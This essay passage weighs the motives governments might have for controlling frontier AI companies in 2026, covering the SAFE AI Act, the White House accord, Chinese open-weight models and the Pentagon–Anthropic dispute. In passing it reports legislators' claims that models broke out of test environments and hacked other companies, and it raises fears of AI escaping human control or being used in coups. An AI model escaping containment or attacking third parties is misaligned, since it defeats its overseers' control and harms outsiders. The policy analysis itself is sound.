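The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for a federal framework and objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If so, a law could let officials refuse models before they could reliably decide which ones to refuse.

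American politicians disagree about where this expertise should sit. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are released or used internally, which would cover cases like OpenAI's agent in Australia. Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

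Expertise better explains why a government holds back than why it acts. A government that seized a developer it did not know how to run would have to have some other motive.

### National control

A government may want domestic control of the AI its country depends on. A government with this motive would object to foreign AI even if it were cheap and had harmed nobody, and would trust its own companies much more.

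The Republican chairs of two House committees raised this kind of objection on November 20, 2026. They reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies liked the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

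China can't switch off a model that an American company runs on its own computers, so the danger would have to come from something else, such as hidden flaws or reliance on Chinese developers for the next version. In any case, the chairmen's remedy would replace Chinese private companies with American ones rather than give the state control of AI.

Other governments worry about depending on either the United States or China. In 2025 South Korea chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to compete with government support to build a national AI model. That year the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, which it plans to build with private partners.

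These programmes strengthen domestic companies, so a state that wants national control can end up relying more on private developers. But a government might take control of a national AI company that was falling behind, or one that a foreign buyer wanted, much as Britain ended the Hudson's Bay Company's rule when the company looked too weak to keep the Americans out.

If a government restricted its own AI developers as severely as foreign ones, or kept using foreign AI for sensitive work when it had a good domestic alternative, that would be evidence against national control as its motive.

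### Who would gain from a mutual ban?

Britain gave up privateering because its rivals needed privateers more than it did. A government with the same motive would support an international limit on AI if it expected the limit to hurt its rivals more than itself. Which side the limit would hurt more depends on what the countries agree to ban.

| Mutual ban | United States | China | Countries without leading developers |
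|---|---|---|---|
| Training more capable models | Keeps its lead but can't extend it | Has to stop catching up | Fall no further behind but miss later benefits |
| Releasing the weights of powerful models | Loses little, since its leading companies mostly sell access | Loses an important way to win foreign users | Lose cheap models that they can run themselves |

China could object to a ban on training much as the United States objected to the Declaration of Paris, because the ban would preserve the stronger side's advantage. A ban on releasing model weights is closer to what Britain wanted in 1856, because it would deprive the weaker competitor of a tool that the stronger one hardly needs. But the House chairmen want more American open models, so they seem to prefer competing with China's models to banning them.

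If both governments thought that more capable models might escape human control, each could gain from a ban on training them, even if the other gained more. Each would still have to check that the other was complying, and a training run is easier to hide than a privateer, which neutral countries could see in their ports.

Rival states might also restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the threat of sabotage could deter any country from seeking such dominance.

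Strategic advantage doesn't explain every proposed limit on AI. The SAFE AI Act would let American officials restrict how fast a company's models become more capable, but they couldn't restrict developers in China the same way. A legislator who cared only about staying ahead would want China to accept a similar limit first.

### Arguments over a state-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the United States would have one by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that letting a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be reckless. He expected the companies to stay involved, perhaps working for the government under contract as aircraft manufacturers do.

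His argument was mainly about national security, but he also feared that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overpower the state. He thought a government project would be safer because it would have a chain of command and be subject to the constitutional checks that had restrained American presidents and generals for two centuries.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang replied that such a crash programme would alarm China and invite sabotage, since nobody could hide data centres that large. This is a stronger argument against racing for dominance than against state ownership, because a rival that feared a government's project could also fear a private company's, particularly if it expected the company to share its technology with the army.

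Another objection is that public control could be more dangerous than private control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group might use AI to seize power, including heads of state among the possible plotters. Rulers have needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, but obedient AI systems could replace them. If that is right, a single government project would protect the state from company executives but put the best AI and the army under the same leaders. Whether the project made a country safer would depend on how well the country's courts, legislature and officials could restrain those leaders.

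In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control on more general grounds. He argues that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central management or even public ownership, and that the reasons are always safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. He may be right that politicians reuse these reasons, but the reasons could still be sound this time, because a general pattern can't show how dangerous a particular technology is.

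At least one American bill leaves open public ownership of AI. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and recommend how to oversee them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary by a research institute that fears AI could cause a catastrophe, notes approvingly that even nationalisation could be considered. But nationalisation is only one possible outcome, because the bill's text on congress.wiki also calls for recommendations on standards, certification and licensing.

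If governments are motivated by fear of private power, we should expect them to act against an AI company even if its systems have caused no harm. European states showed little of this fear towards the chartered companies, whose armies were mostly far away. The leading American AI companies are in the United States, so the US government cannot be reassured by distance.

### Self-policing and the September accord

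On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. According to Basu, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

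The accord had no dates at first. In December the signatories agreed to do three things by the end of the month:

- form internal teams to monitor the safety of their models;
- hire outside auditors;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that breaks the accord risks mainly its reputation and stricter rules later, whereas the owners of an American privateer in 1812 could lose their bond if the ship broke the rules.

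A government that feared AI companies would hardly let them hire their own auditors. The accord better fits the motives of cost and expertise, since the companies provide the money and the staff. It also fits a wish to keep American companies ahead, which Basu says Trump increasingly treats as central to his legacy. But the document mentions future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the December dates, so the administration evidently sees AI as a security matter as well as a commercial one.

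### The draft SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, do not trust self-policing. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a draft text, which Targeted News Service dates to December 2.

Under the draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, whereas in the *Alabama* case the government paid instead of the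 shipbuilders.

The bill would almost immediately let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. It would give the state a great deal of authority over AI development but leave the companies privately owned.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the legislation. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. She also mentioned threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Maloy wanted outsiders to check the companies' work, and Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. None of the three mentioned complaints from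 foreign governments.

These reasons are mostly about companies losing control of their systems. A company that could not contain its models would be dangerous even if its executives did not want to challenge the state. Fear of private power concerns the opposite case, in which executives have complete control of a very powerful system.

Some campaigners distrust the companies themselves. On September 16 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition accused the companies of not being fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. It asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits,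 not public ownership.

One politician can have several motives. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support an earlier federal bill, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group. When she and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, presented that bill in June, they also said they wanted the United States to lead the world in shaping AI.

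### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to change its terms for using Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until February 27 to agree.

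Officials threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which would discourage defence contractors from using Claude. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused to give way. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since officials were treating his company as a danger and its product as essential.

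On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would apply the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night, and Anthropic later sued.

The department's stated reason was that a private company should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Nobody claimed that Claude had attacked a foreign network or that another state had complained. The dispute is therefore some of the best evidence that a government may act against an AI company simply because the company refuses its demands.

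The dispute is weaker evidence that the government wanted to take over the company. The department wanted to decide how to use Claude, the first of Thomson's three questions about armed forces, but did not ask to own Anthropic or run its research. Forcing the company to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act would have moved closer to state allocation. Instead, the government stopped buying from Anthropic and turned to a competitor.

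It could do this because it had other suppliers. The British government gave way to the East India Company at Pondichéry because it depended on the company to feed its troops. If one developer had a model far better than any other, Washington would similarly have to choose between accepting the developer's terms and taking control. Fear of private power may therefore depend more on whether the government can replace AI companies than on how large they become.

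Other motives may have contributed. The department presumably wanted as much freedom as possible to use a capable military tool. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", which suggests political hostility. The company still signed his accord seven months later, so that hostility was either limited or outweighed by the need for Anthropic's cooperation.

### What officials say and what they do

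The stated reasons for any of these decisions may not be the real ones. Frederick Robinson's opponents did not believe his denial that Spain was behind the enlistment bill of 1819. Historians know why Palmerston wanted to abolish privateering because they can read what he wrote to the queen, but they have few comparable papers about AI so far.

Politicians have reasons to talk about safety whatever their private motives. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI. A politician who sponsors a safety bill might be worried about AI, the next election, or both.

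The Trump administration may already exercise much of the authority that it says it does not want. It praises self-policing and says it prefers cooperation to regulation, but Hashim and colleagues write that the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.
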